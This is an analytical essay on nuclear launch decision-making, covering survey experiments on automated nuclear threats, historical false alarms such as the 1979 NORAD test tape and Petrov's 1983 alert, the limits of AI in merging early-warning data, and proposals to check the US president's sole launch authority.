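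Lin leaves open whether computers will ever be capable of compassion or mercy, but he sees little progress towards it. Leaders may also lack these qualities, or lose them in a panic. That is a reason to let software object before a launch, which does not require giving it the power to order a launch.

### Would an automated threat work better?

The argument for automation that has the most direct experimental support is about bargaining. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, so a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that a leader who hands the launch decision to a computer similarly gives up the ability to back down.

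An experiment in Britain tested this with a fictional crisis set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Every participant first read a vague warning that did not threaten nuclear use. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO carried out such strikes. In one version of this threat, Putin kept control of the launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO carried out the strikes, and said whether Britain should join them.

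The first study, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, and about half read each explicit version. Those who read about automation put the chance of nuclear use more than 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and the chance of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher. Twenty percent of the automation group strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group.

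The texts in this study stated that either "a computer" or Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed those sentences for a second study of about 1,060 people in February 2024. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

The third study, in October 2024, was a survey of 117 members of Parliament that used the softer wording. Each MP read both explicit versions in random order.

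| MPs' average answers | Vague threat | Explicit, not automated | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Reluctance to cross the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Making the threat explicit affected the MPs more than automating it did. They found the automated threat no more believable than the one Putin controlled, and saw no significantly greater risk of an accident. They were still slightly more reluctant to defy it, by 0.18 points on the scale, and support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about a machine nobody can bargain with, or may have thought that backing down from it would be easier to explain to voters. They did not test either explanation.

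A later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), says that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. That is broadly right for the public, apart from the exception in the second study. For the MPs, who are closer to real decision-makers, the 2025 paper supports only the claim that automated threats made them more willing to back down.

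Participants also did not have to verify the threat, because they read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. A real government could hardly verify what an enemy's computer would do or whether someone had kept a secret override, as Lin's point about inspections implies. MPs may also act differently in a war than their survey answers suggest, and the results come from one country facing one adversary.

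Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation, and they warn that it could increase the risk of nuclear use, but they identify a reason states might be tempted by it. An automated threat is stronger because the leader cannot choose to hold back, so a state that keeps that choice gives up whatever bargaining advantage automation offers. Among the MPs, that advantage was small. Explicit threats of either kind also had a drawback for the side making them, because in the first study they made the British public more willing to increase military spending and less willing to give up the country's own nuclear weapons.

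## Who has to judge whether a warning is real

Several people can question a warning before it reaches a leader. A sensor operator watches one radar or satellite system. The crew of a warning center compares reports from many sensors. An assessing commander (in the American system, the head of NORAD) then states whether North America is under attack. Anyone writing a requirement for human judgment has to decide which of these posts needs a person, and the best evidence for that choice is how past false alarms ended.

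Small false alarms are routine. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 1,544 routine conferences among American duty officers in 1979, and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. More serious cases went to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. There were four of these in 1979 and the first half of 1980. The highest-level conference, which would have included the president, had never taken place.

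### The Moon over Greenland, 1960

On October 5, 1960, a missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland that had been in service for less than a week picked up echoes from the Moon, and the system misidentified them as a possible missile threat. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a declassified official history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, describes the incident briefly. The system predicted no impact points, and both NORAD and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false. Engineers later improved the filters.

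The staff had good reason to be suspicious. The station had four search radars but lacked the tracking radar that was supposed to reduce false alarms, according to *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964* by Ray, an Air Force historian. Budget limits had delayed the tracking radar, and construction only began that month. Neither history records whether anyone thought about the missing radar that night.

Popular accounts are more dramatic. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* reports that a senior NORAD officer asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was, and relaxed when told he was in New York. This would be a good example of using political knowledge to judge a warning, but the source is weak. The official history mentions neither detail and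 doesn't state how long the alarm lasted.

### A test that looked like an attack, 1979

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter, in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), that a test scenario had entered the live warning display. The NORAD staff could not immediately tell that it was false. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who received some sensor data directly, noticed inconsistencies within a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. A threat assessment conference conclusively rejected the alarm in less than six minutes.

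Even at that speed, the staff might not finish rejecting a false alarm about a submarine attack from near the American coast before the president's six-minute deadline.

Accounts of the cause differ. Lin repeats the familiar story that someone loaded a training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Software that simulated an attack was testing NORAD's computers and "inexplicably" moved into the regular display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but was refused for lack of money.

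It is also unclear how far the alarm went. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, but Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had raised their alert. According to a later National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded eight minutes into the alarm that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown had reasons to reassure the president, so his memo is not conclusive.

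Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that an assistant, William Odom, woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security advisor, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates's account is usually linked to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates the calls to June 3, 1980. The June date fits better because that alarm began shortly before 2:30 a.m. in Washington, and Odom wrote that he had listened to that night's conference.

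### A faulty chip, 1980

The June alarm is the best documented. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed it from declassified papers. At about 2:25 a.m. a display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Hart and Goldwater report that SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Within about two minutes, SAC had nonetheless ordered bomber crews to start their engines, a precaution it took even when it knew the data were ambiguous. The display cleared and then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At 2:37 the Pentagon's display also began to show an attack, and soon it listed 220 missiles that had supposedly landed.

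The fault was in equipment that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. NORAD constantly checked the lines by sending messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens were correct throughout, and its staff could not see what the other posts were receiving.

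Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognized the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack and differed from post to post. Brown's memo to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), adds that the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start.

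Even so, it took 33 minutes to end the alert. NORAD had judged the information false by 2:40, but nine minutes later the Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater describe the conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation far too generous, and he has a point, because the conference triggered further steps, including the takeoff of an airborne command post in the Pacific.

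Three days later, the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. SAC again ordered its crews to start their engines, although everyone now knew that the system could produce false reports. The duty officers ended their conference within about four minutes, but SAC kept its alert going for another 13 minutes.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way come close to unleashing nuclear war. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, was more worried. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) says that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis," and in 1985 a GAO witness testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." They were partly judging different risks, since a false warning could cause a crisis without bringing the country close to a launch. Starting bomber engines, for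 example, is far short of a launch order, but Soviet intelligence might have noticed it.

### Petrov's five missiles, 1983

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. According to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. The satellites reported first one American missile and eventually five, according to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022). Petrov's job was to alert his superiors, but he told them that the alarm was false.

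Petrov had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, and no radar had confirmed the five that the satellites reported. He also doubted the satellite system, which was new. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from clouds triggered the false alarm.

Petrov's story has become a standard argument for human control. He reported the alarm as false, and the computer had also sent it up the chain of command automatically. RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, summarizes the political scientist Nathan Orlando's argument that people prevented disaster by departing from their instructions. In this version, Petrov did not report the alarm, which is wrong, and his superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had.

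Blair and Podvig disagree about what would have happened if Petrov had reported a real attack. Blair thought that Soviet leaders, with only a couple of minutes to decide, would have retaliated. Podvig argues that at least three higher levels of command would have examined the alarm, and that the Soviet Union had built its forces to absorb an attack before retaliating. In his view, the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command to prepare the forces, and the Soviet Union would have launched nothing until nuclear weapons exploded on its territory. If Podvig is right, Petrov made a good decision that probably did not save the world by itself. The decision is just as impressive either way, because Petrov could not have known what would follow.

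### A research rocket, 1995

In January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Early in its flight it resembled a missile fired from a submarine. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alarm went all the way to President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated his nuclear briefcase. After some minutes it was clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

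This alarm is less well documented than the American ones. Russia has published no inquiry comparable to the Senate's, and analysts disagree about how seriously Yeltsin and his officers took the warning. The case is still useful because the best evidence that the alarm was false was a letter that someone had failed to pass on.

### What the doubters used

| Alarm | Other sensors | Knowledge of the system's faults | Expectations of a real attack | Time to reject | Highest level reached |
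|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | None recorded | Radar new and incomplete | No impact points | Not recorded | NORAD and SAC |
| November 1979 | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Little help at first | Little help, since the test imitated an attack | Under 6 minutes (Brown) | Threat assessment conference |
| June 3, 1980 | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Errors known to occur | Erratic numbers | Within minutes; 33 to end the alert | Threat assessment conference, probably Brzezinski |
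| Petrov, 1983 | No radar confirmation | Satellite system new | Too few missiles | Minutes; no official timeline | Higher Soviet command |
| Norway, 1995 | Not public | Not public | Rocket heading elsewhere | Minutes | President |

In the two well-documented American false alarms, officers relied mainly on other sensors to judge whether the warning was real. Their expectations of what an attack would look like helped in 1980 but not in 1979, when the screens showed an all-out attack on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles (Wright 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*).

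Petrov's evidence was weaker. Radar had not confirmed the attack, but that meant little, because missiles from the United States would not yet have come within range. He had only his doubts about the satellites and his belief that nobody would start a war with five missiles. That belief was reasonable in 1983, but it could have been wrong, because five missiles might have been a limited strike, an attack on the leadership, or the first part of a larger attack that the satellites had not fully detected. The same belief would be a worse guide today, since Chambers and colleagues think that limited nuclear use in a regional war is the most likely emergency.

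### If AI merged the data first

If software combined all the sensor data into one assessment, the crew would lose the clue from the other sensors unless they could still see each sensor's report separately. In June 1980 the false numbers came from a processed display, and officers rejected them because they could also see the unprocessed data. Podvig asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an assessment from a sophisticated AI system instead of erratic numbers. Calling NORAD might not have helped if NORAD did not know how the software had produced the assessment.

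Better analysis would not have prevented that alarm, because NORAD's computers had correctly found no attack. The error arose while the result was being sent to the other posts, so SAC would still have seen 2,020 missiles even if an AI system at NORAD had analyzed the data correctly.

The 1979 alarm is a harder case. Lin expected an AI system to classify it as a real attack, but Brown's memo suggests that this depends on where the software gets its data. The real sensors were reporting normally, so software connected directly to them could have detected within seconds that their data contradicted the alarm. Software that used the output of NORAD's computer would have misclassified the alarm as real. That software might have assigned an especially high probability to an attack, because developers would have to train it on simulated attacks much like the one on the screen.

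Merging could also remove the disagreement between command posts, which was one of the clues that the 1980 alarms were false. When NORAD switched to its backup computer after the second June alarm, all the posts began to receive the same information. This prevents confusion, but an error at the source then looks the same at every post.

Knowledge of how the system fails would be the hardest clue to preserve. Crews learned about false signals by handling thousands of minor events. If software resolved those events before anyone saw them, new crews would get little practice, and an update could change the software's mistakes just as crews were learning to recognize them.

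Software could still have helped in some of these cases. Even without AI, a simple check could flag a display that shows 200 missiles when no sensor has detected any. In 1995, a system that compared radar tracks with announced launches might have identified the Norwegian rocket immediately, if someone had entered the launch notice. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) suggests using several AI models trained on different data and keeping early warning able to work without AI. Using several models would protect against a flaw in one of them, but not against a faulty sensor that supplies them all, so the crew would still need the separate sensor readings.

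### What a record of successes can prove

The record shows that people can recognize a false alarm, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the same people would recognize a real attack. People were right every time, but every alarm was false, so an officer who rejected all warnings without looking at them would have the same perfect record.

The officials who investigated in 1980 saw this problem. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if false data had come first. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one. An enemy could exploit this by sending false data into the system before an attack.

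The record of false alarms would look reassuring even if the system had been quite dangerous, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left no one to write an inquiry. The record also comes almost entirely from peacetime. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that officers might have been jumpier, and might have launched bombers, if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. Petrov's case is some evidence against this, though only a single example.

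People also caused or prolonged several of the alarms. NORAD ran its tests on a live system, Russian officials failed to pass on a notice, and SAC ordered its crews to their planes on June 6 because its procedures required it. The checklist used in the June alarms had no entry for a display that made no sense. Podvig concludes from those alarms that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything," since people follow checklists even when the evidence in front of them contradicts the alarm.

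The record therefore supports the claim that a person can stop errors the system's designers did not expect, if that person can compare a warning with independent evidence and is allowed to act on the comparison. This is narrower than the claim people usually draw from the Petrov case. Experiments are needed to measure how well people make that comparison when the evidence is mixed or when a machine's assessment is worded confidently.

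### The sensor operator

Operators are closest to the data and know their equipment best. An operator may recognize interference or a failing part that looks like a missile to everyone else. But each operator sees only a small part of the available information. In October 1979 a falling rocket body registered as a submarine-launched missile on a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon, which led to a threat assessment conference. In March 1980 the sensors correctly detected four Soviet missiles on a training launch, but one seemed to be on a path that could reach the United States, and nobody at a single radar could have worked out what the launch meant.

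Judgment about whether the country is under attack should therefore move up to the warning center, and software can do much of the routine sorting. A person should still judge whether the sensor is working properly. Petrov's case suggests that this person should be able to add doubts to an alarm but not delete it. The alarm went to his superiors automatically, and he told them why he doubted it. An operator who could delete an alarm might hide a real attack, but the operator's knowledge would be wasted if he or she could only forward it. Software that sorts signals should likewise keep the ones it rejects where someone can check them.

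### The warning-center crew

The case for human judgment is strongest in deciding whether a warning is real, because officers checked warnings in 1979 and 1980 by comparing the displays with the sensors. A crew can do that only if some sensor data reach it without passing through the software it is checking.

The repairs of 1980 are a good starting point for a modern requirement, because each would still be useful if an AI system produced NORAD's report. NORAD installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts and stopped using the attack format for test messages. The posts kept a voice line open so they could identify false displays quickly. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

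Crews also need permission to say that they do not trust the system. Podvig suggests that a checklist entry for this might have helped in 1980. Marking the entry should have a consequence, such as pausing automatic escalation while the crew checks the sensors. It should not cancel the warning, because the system could be faulty on the day of a real attack.

Removing the crew would save three minutes at most. The country would lose the people who caught the errors in 1979 and 1980, and the president would hear about some alarms that now go no further than the duty officers.

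### The assessing commander

The commander can add little to the technical analysis in a few minutes, and could easily end up just repeating the software's conclusion. The post is still worth keeping because someone has to take responsibility for the assessment and end an alarm that others are still acting on. On June 3, 1980, NORAD rejected the warning several times before its formal "no" at 2:54, and the conference ended three minutes later. A requirement should specify which statement ends an alarm and who has to obey it. The commander should also hear the crew's view before seeing the software's level of confidence, so that the two can be compared.

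Hart and Goldwater wanted to separate the job of judging a warning from the job of responding to it, because the two involve different considerations and both would be done under extreme pressure. They admitted that there had been little or no formal study of the question, but nobody they asked disagreed. An officer who is responsible for saving bombers or missiles has a reason to treat an uncertain warning as real, as SAC did twice in four days.

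In Blair's account of the president's call, the head of Strategic Command both describes the threat and recommends a response. A better procedure would have the NORAD commander give the assessment, including any doubts among the crew, before anyone mentions a response. The same separation should apply to software. If one AI system both assessed the attack and proposed the response, an error in the assessment would carry over into the recommendation, and the two would appear to support each other.

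## Whether one leader should decide alone

In the United States, officers assess warnings of an attack, but the president alone decides how to respond. Harry Truman established this rule before intercontinental missiles existed, and he wanted it to make nuclear use harder. Officials now defend it mainly by citing the need for speed.

### How presidents got the power

Truman had little part in ordering the atomic bombings of August 1945. The first memo he read about the bomb's development, which Knight-Boyle quotes, already assumed that the United States would use the bomb against Japan. In July the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff approved an order for the bomber force to drop the first bomb after about August 3 and further bombs as they became ready. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the project, later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference."

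On August 10, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, replied: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." According to a cabinet member's diary, Truman said the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put atomic weapons in civilian custody and let the president decide when to hand them to the armed forces. It did not require his approval for each use, and the bombs had no locks. In July 1948 Truman said that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use one. That September the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, a policy paper that left the decision to use atomic weapons in war to the president, "when he considers such decision to be required."

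Within a decade, presidents were more worried about acting too late. In the mid-1950s the United States had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send a nuclear order, so Dwight Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, known as predelegation. In 1956 it covered only air defense. By 1959 certain commanders could answer a major attack with nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president in time. Standing orders also called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, until Lyndon Johnson's advisers persuaded him to change them in 1968. Knight-Boyle dates the end of the last formal predelegation to 1992, while Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, puts the rollback at about 1993.

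For much of the Cold War, then, the president was not the only person who could start a nuclear war. Predelegation is also a reason to be cautious about having more people share the decision. Requiring shared consent lets more people prevent a launch, but a government that fears losing its leader tends to give more people the power to launch.

### What the rule permits

The president's sole authority covers first use as well as retaliation. The Congressional Research Service derives this power from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, while Knight-Boyle attributes it largely to policy tradition. American policy reserves nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances" and vital interests, but the Congressional Research Service identifies only one legal barrier to first use, the law of armed conflict. Under that law, a strike must be militarily necessary, distinguish military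 targets from civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its objective.

In a 2023 poll, 61 percent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. El Baz reports in *Most Americans Are Uncomfortable with the Policy of Nuclear Sole Authority* that the figure was 73 percent among Republicans and 48 percent among Democrats. Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president, so some respondents were probably judging him rather than the policy. More respondents wanted military leaders to have a great deal or a fair amount of influence on nuclear policy (77 percent) than wanted this for the president (71 percent) or Congress (70 percent). Truman wanted to keep the decision away from the military, and an Arms Control Association article that argues for stronger checks still describes this as a strength of the present procedure.

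### Who could refuse an order

The duty officer at the Pentagon command center, usually a one-star general or admiral but sometimes a colonel, is in the best position to stop an order, because the center turns the president's words into a launch message. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that this officer should respond to an unprompted order by asking questions rather than refusing it. He found it implausible, though theoretically possible, that an officer would simply carry out an illegal order.

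The head of Strategic Command can also object, but only if the call includes him before the order goes out. Blair explains that the command center sends the message directly to the submarines, bombers and missile crews, and to Strategic Command at the same time. By law, the ordinary chain of command runs through the defense secretary unless the president directs otherwise, but the launch procedure leaves the secretary out.

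Lawyers do most of their work beforehand, when they review the prepared options, but whether an option is legal still depends on the crisis. Inkstick's *Presidents do have limits on nuclear use but need more* explains that a particular Russian attack would make some of the options lawful but not others. The president does not need a lawyer's approval when giving the order. Lawyers would almost certainly give their opinion, but the officers who handle the order, who are not lawyers, decide whether to accept that opinion.

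The law is also more permissive than people may expect. Weaver, the former Joint Staff planner, told Knight-Boyle that a strike that kills 7 million Russian civilians but saves 170 million Americans would be proportionate, if someone could show it would have that effect. He worried more about a president who becomes erratic during a war, when a legal case for a strike is easier to make, than about one who goes mad on an ordinary day.

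An officer who doubts that an order is legal also faces unequal risks. Military law requires officers to refuse illegal orders, but someone who wrongly refuses a legal one could go to prison for five years, or face execution in wartime. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. CNAS's *The President (Probably) Isn’t Going To Nuke Anything This Week* (2021) is right that a president cannot use nuclear weapons however he likes, but much depends on how one officer responds in a few minutes.

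### Why launch crews are a weak check

A missile crew cannot judge whether a strike is lawful. Its members sit underground with a short coded message that does not include the president's reasons for the order or whether an attack is under way, so they have to presume that an authentic order is legal. In October 1973, Blair's crew in Montana received an order to prepare to fire. He learned only later that senior officials had raised the alert without Richard Nixon, who was asleep.

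The voting arrangement weakens this check further. Any two of a squadron's five crews can launch its missiles, so four crews must refuse to stop a launch. Four officers could stop it if each belonged to a different crew, but six could fail if they made up only three crews.

Suppose each officer had a one-in-five chance of refusing, independently of the others. Each crew would have a 64 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8) of casting its vote, and the chance of at least two votes would be about 94 percent. Even if each officer had a 50 percent chance of refusing, the squadron would still launch about 37 percent of the time. In reality, the officers' choices would not be independent because they would all be reacting to the same message, but an ambiguous message is unlikely to make most of them refuse.

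The arrangement prevents one rogue crew from launching alone and allows a squadron that has lost three crews to still fire. Refusal could matter more on a submarine, where a launch reportedly needs four people, but it would stop only that submarine. A policy requiring human judgment should not rely on the crews as a check on the president's decision.

### Schlesinger and Milley

Senior officials have twice tried to make themselves a check on a president's power to order a nuclear launch. In 1974, according to Knight-Boyle, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by Nixon's behavior, told military officials to get approval from him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear order. Blair places the instruction before the alert of October 1973. The disagreement over the date shows how informal the arrangement was.

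After the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, Gen. Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, advised officers in the nuclear command system to call him if the president gave a nuclear order. He later told Congress in a memo that he belonged to the "chain of communication" but not the "chain of command," and that his role was to help authenticate an order and make sure the president was "fully informed." This was a more modest claim than Schlesinger's, since Milley asked to be on the call but did not demand that officers get his approval.

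Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had clear legal power to stop an order. Officers had no obligation to follow their instructions, and a president in a hurry could have finished the call before either man joined it. In April 2026 a retired CIA analyst claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had stopped Donald Trump from using the nuclear codes. International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes* repeats Newsweek's finding that nothing corroborates the story, and notes that the procedure gives the chairman no veto.

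Informal resistance can also do damage when it works. If one general is allowed to quietly block a president who seems unstable, another may block one who is merely unpopular. *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) therefore argues for giving any resistance a clear legal basis.

### Two certificates

Under their proposal, the defense secretary or a designee would certify that an order to use nuclear weapons first really came from the president, and the attorney general or a designee would certify that it was legal. They exempted "conditions of enemy attack" so that the requirement would not delay retaliation. The certifications would make a justified order harder to resist, because officers who doubted it would know that someone had checked it. They could also help catch a false order sent by a hacker or a rogue aide.

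The defense secretary would confirm only where the order came from. Blair would go further and have the secretary confirm that a first strike served the national security interest. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, he says the attorney general might have to certify, among other things, that the strike was proportionate and that no alternative would be sufficient. He also wants a first-use order to go through senior civilians and officers before it can reach the crews. This addition is important because a certificate is a weak safeguard if the command center can send the order without it.

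Knight-Boyle objects that officials would have to argue about whether an "enemy attack" was under way, and that this could delay a response and weaken deterrence. She also thinks it undemocratic to give unelected officials an effective veto. However, the present system already relies on an unelected duty officer to refuse an illegal order, and a cabinet member with legal staff is better placed to judge whether an order is legal. Singh (2018), in *Unchecked and Unbalanced*, prefers approval within the executive branch partly because it would relieve the military of that task.

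A more serious problem is that the president appoints both officials and can fire them, so they might approve whatever he wanted. But he would still have to persuade or dismiss them during a crisis, and either would alert other people that something was wrong.

Representative Scott Peters introduced a bill in 2025 that takes a similar approach. congress.wiki's *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* summarizes it as requiring certification by the defense secretary, with exceptions for war, the aftermath of a nuclear attack, and launch on warning. The exception for war is a large gap because it would remove the check in the situation that worries Weaver most.

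### Approval by Congress

*S. 192* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, would forbid spending federal money on a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. The bill's findings state that a first strike without a declaration of war would violate the Constitution. The proposal best fits a situation in which a president wants to start a nuclear war in peacetime, when Congress would have time to meet.

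The 2017 definition of "first use," described in the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons*, left it to the president to determine that an enemy had launched a nuclear strike. The 2025 definition, quoted in Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, requires the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to confirm to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike." A president could therefore no longer avoid the rule by announcing that an attack had begun. But the wording does not settle whether missiles still in flight count as a strike. If they do not, the bill would also forbid launch on warning unless Congress had authorized it. Peters's bill avoids this question by naming launch on warning as an exception.

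Opponents argue that Congress cannot tell a commander in chief which of his weapons to use. Singh points out that the drafters of the Constitution gave Congress the power to "declare" war rather than "make" it, and dropped an earlier clause that had let Congress direct military operations. Supporters reply that Congress makes the rules for the armed forces and controls their funding. Matthew Waxman told Blair that there are strong arguments that Congress can restrict first use, but that the Justice Department would probably disagree and that American courts do not decide such disputes. The president and Congress would have to settle the question themselves.

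The United States has also moved away from the procedure the bill relies on. SAN's *Trump’s ‘Epic Fury’ triggers legal questions around executive authority* notes that the country has not formally declared war since World War II, and that Trump attacked Iran in 2026 without approval from Congress. Supporters can take this as proof that the check is needed, and opponents as evidence that a president would ignore it. A spending ban would at least give officers something simple to check, namely whether Congress had voted.

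Blair suggests a smaller body for decisions that cannot wait for the full Congress. It would include the speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate (the senator next in line to the presidency after the speaker), and the leading members of both parties on four defense and intelligence committees. In an emergency, the speaker and the president pro tempore could act for the group. This makes approval faster but not necessarily more likely. Singh worries that a deadlock would make American threats less believable.

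A milder proposal, Representative Slotkin's *H.R. 8902* (U.S. Congress, 2022), would only require the defense secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war. Similar text submitted to the House Rules Committee would require notice only "to the extent practicable." Congress would not gain a veto, but a few more people would learn of the order while it could still be stopped.

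None of these ideas has come close to becoming law. The Senate rejected a similar restriction by 68 votes to 10 in 1972, and The Lobby News' *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* lists the House version as still awaiting a vote. The Iran war has renewed the pressure on Congress. *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) called for action in May, and *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that more than 200 organizations have since appealed to Congress.

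### A second person's consent

The simplest proposal would require another official to agree. The defense secretary is the usual candidate, but is a presidential appointee. Jonas and McWhorter (2021), in *Nuclear Launch Authority*, dismiss a role for the Supreme Court as one of the more ludicrous suggestions. A more developed proposal, by Gronlund, Wright and Fetter (2018), would require the next two people in the line of succession, normally the vice president and the speaker of the House, to agree to any use of nuclear weapons, including retaliation and launch on warning.

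This choice answers some of the usual objections. Both hold elected office, the president cannot fire either of them, and the speaker may come from the other party. If one died, the next person in line could take over. The proposal also allows a return to sole authority if the command center cannot reach the others, so an enemy could not prevent retaliation by killing them. But someone would have to decide how long to keep trying before declaring them unreachable, and during a short-warning attack even a few minutes would be too long.

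The constitutional objection still applies, because a veto over the use of existing weapons directly limits the commander in chief. But the idea is not unusual. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that many nuclear-armed countries give an important role to a civilian defense chief or the head of the general staff, though the details are often unclear.

### Consultation when time allows

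Daniel Post, a professor at the US Naval War College who once advised Strategic Command on nuclear strikes, suggests requiring the president to consult the cabinet, military advisers and the National Security Council when a decision is not urgent. The president would not need their agreement. Post told the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* that "there is little benefit to sole presidential authority" in such cases.

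Requiring the president to consult others before ordering a launch raises the fewest problems for constitutional law and deterrence, because the president keeps the final decision. It is also the easiest proposal to evade. A president could call a meeting, ignore everyone, and give the order, or claim that there was no time to consult. The United States and Britain allowed for the same exception in 1962, when they declared that they intended to consult NATO before using nuclear weapons, but only "if time permits."

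A good rule would name the people the president must consult and specify who decides whether the matter is urgent. It could require the duty officer to confirm that the consultation took place before sending an order. Most officers would find this easier to check than whether a strike was proportionate. A president could adopt such a procedure without Congress, although a successor could cancel it just as easily.

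### Minutes to decide, or days

The table shows where each proposal would apply.

| Proposal | Missiles in flight | First use from peace | First use in a war under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two certificates | Exempt | Applies | Depends on what counts as "enemy attack" |
| Peters's bill | Exempt | Applies | Exempt |
| Approval by Congress | Depends on what counts as a "strike" | Applies | Applies, unless Congress has already authorized nuclear use |
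| Vice president and speaker | Applies if staff can reach them | Applies | Applies |
| Required consultation | Exempt | Applies | Applies if time allows |

With missiles in flight, the president may have between one and eight minutes to decide. Blair doubts that requiring a second signature would help, because it would add neither time nor information, and he would abolish launch on warning instead. A consent rule would also have to specify what happens if nobody answers. If the president could then decide alone, the check would disappear when it is most needed. If no launch could follow, the country would lose the option of firing its silo-based missiles before impact, but its submarines could still retaliate as long as someone survived to give the order. When missiles are already in flight, it makes more sense to improve the assessment and make it practical to wait than to require a second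 signature.

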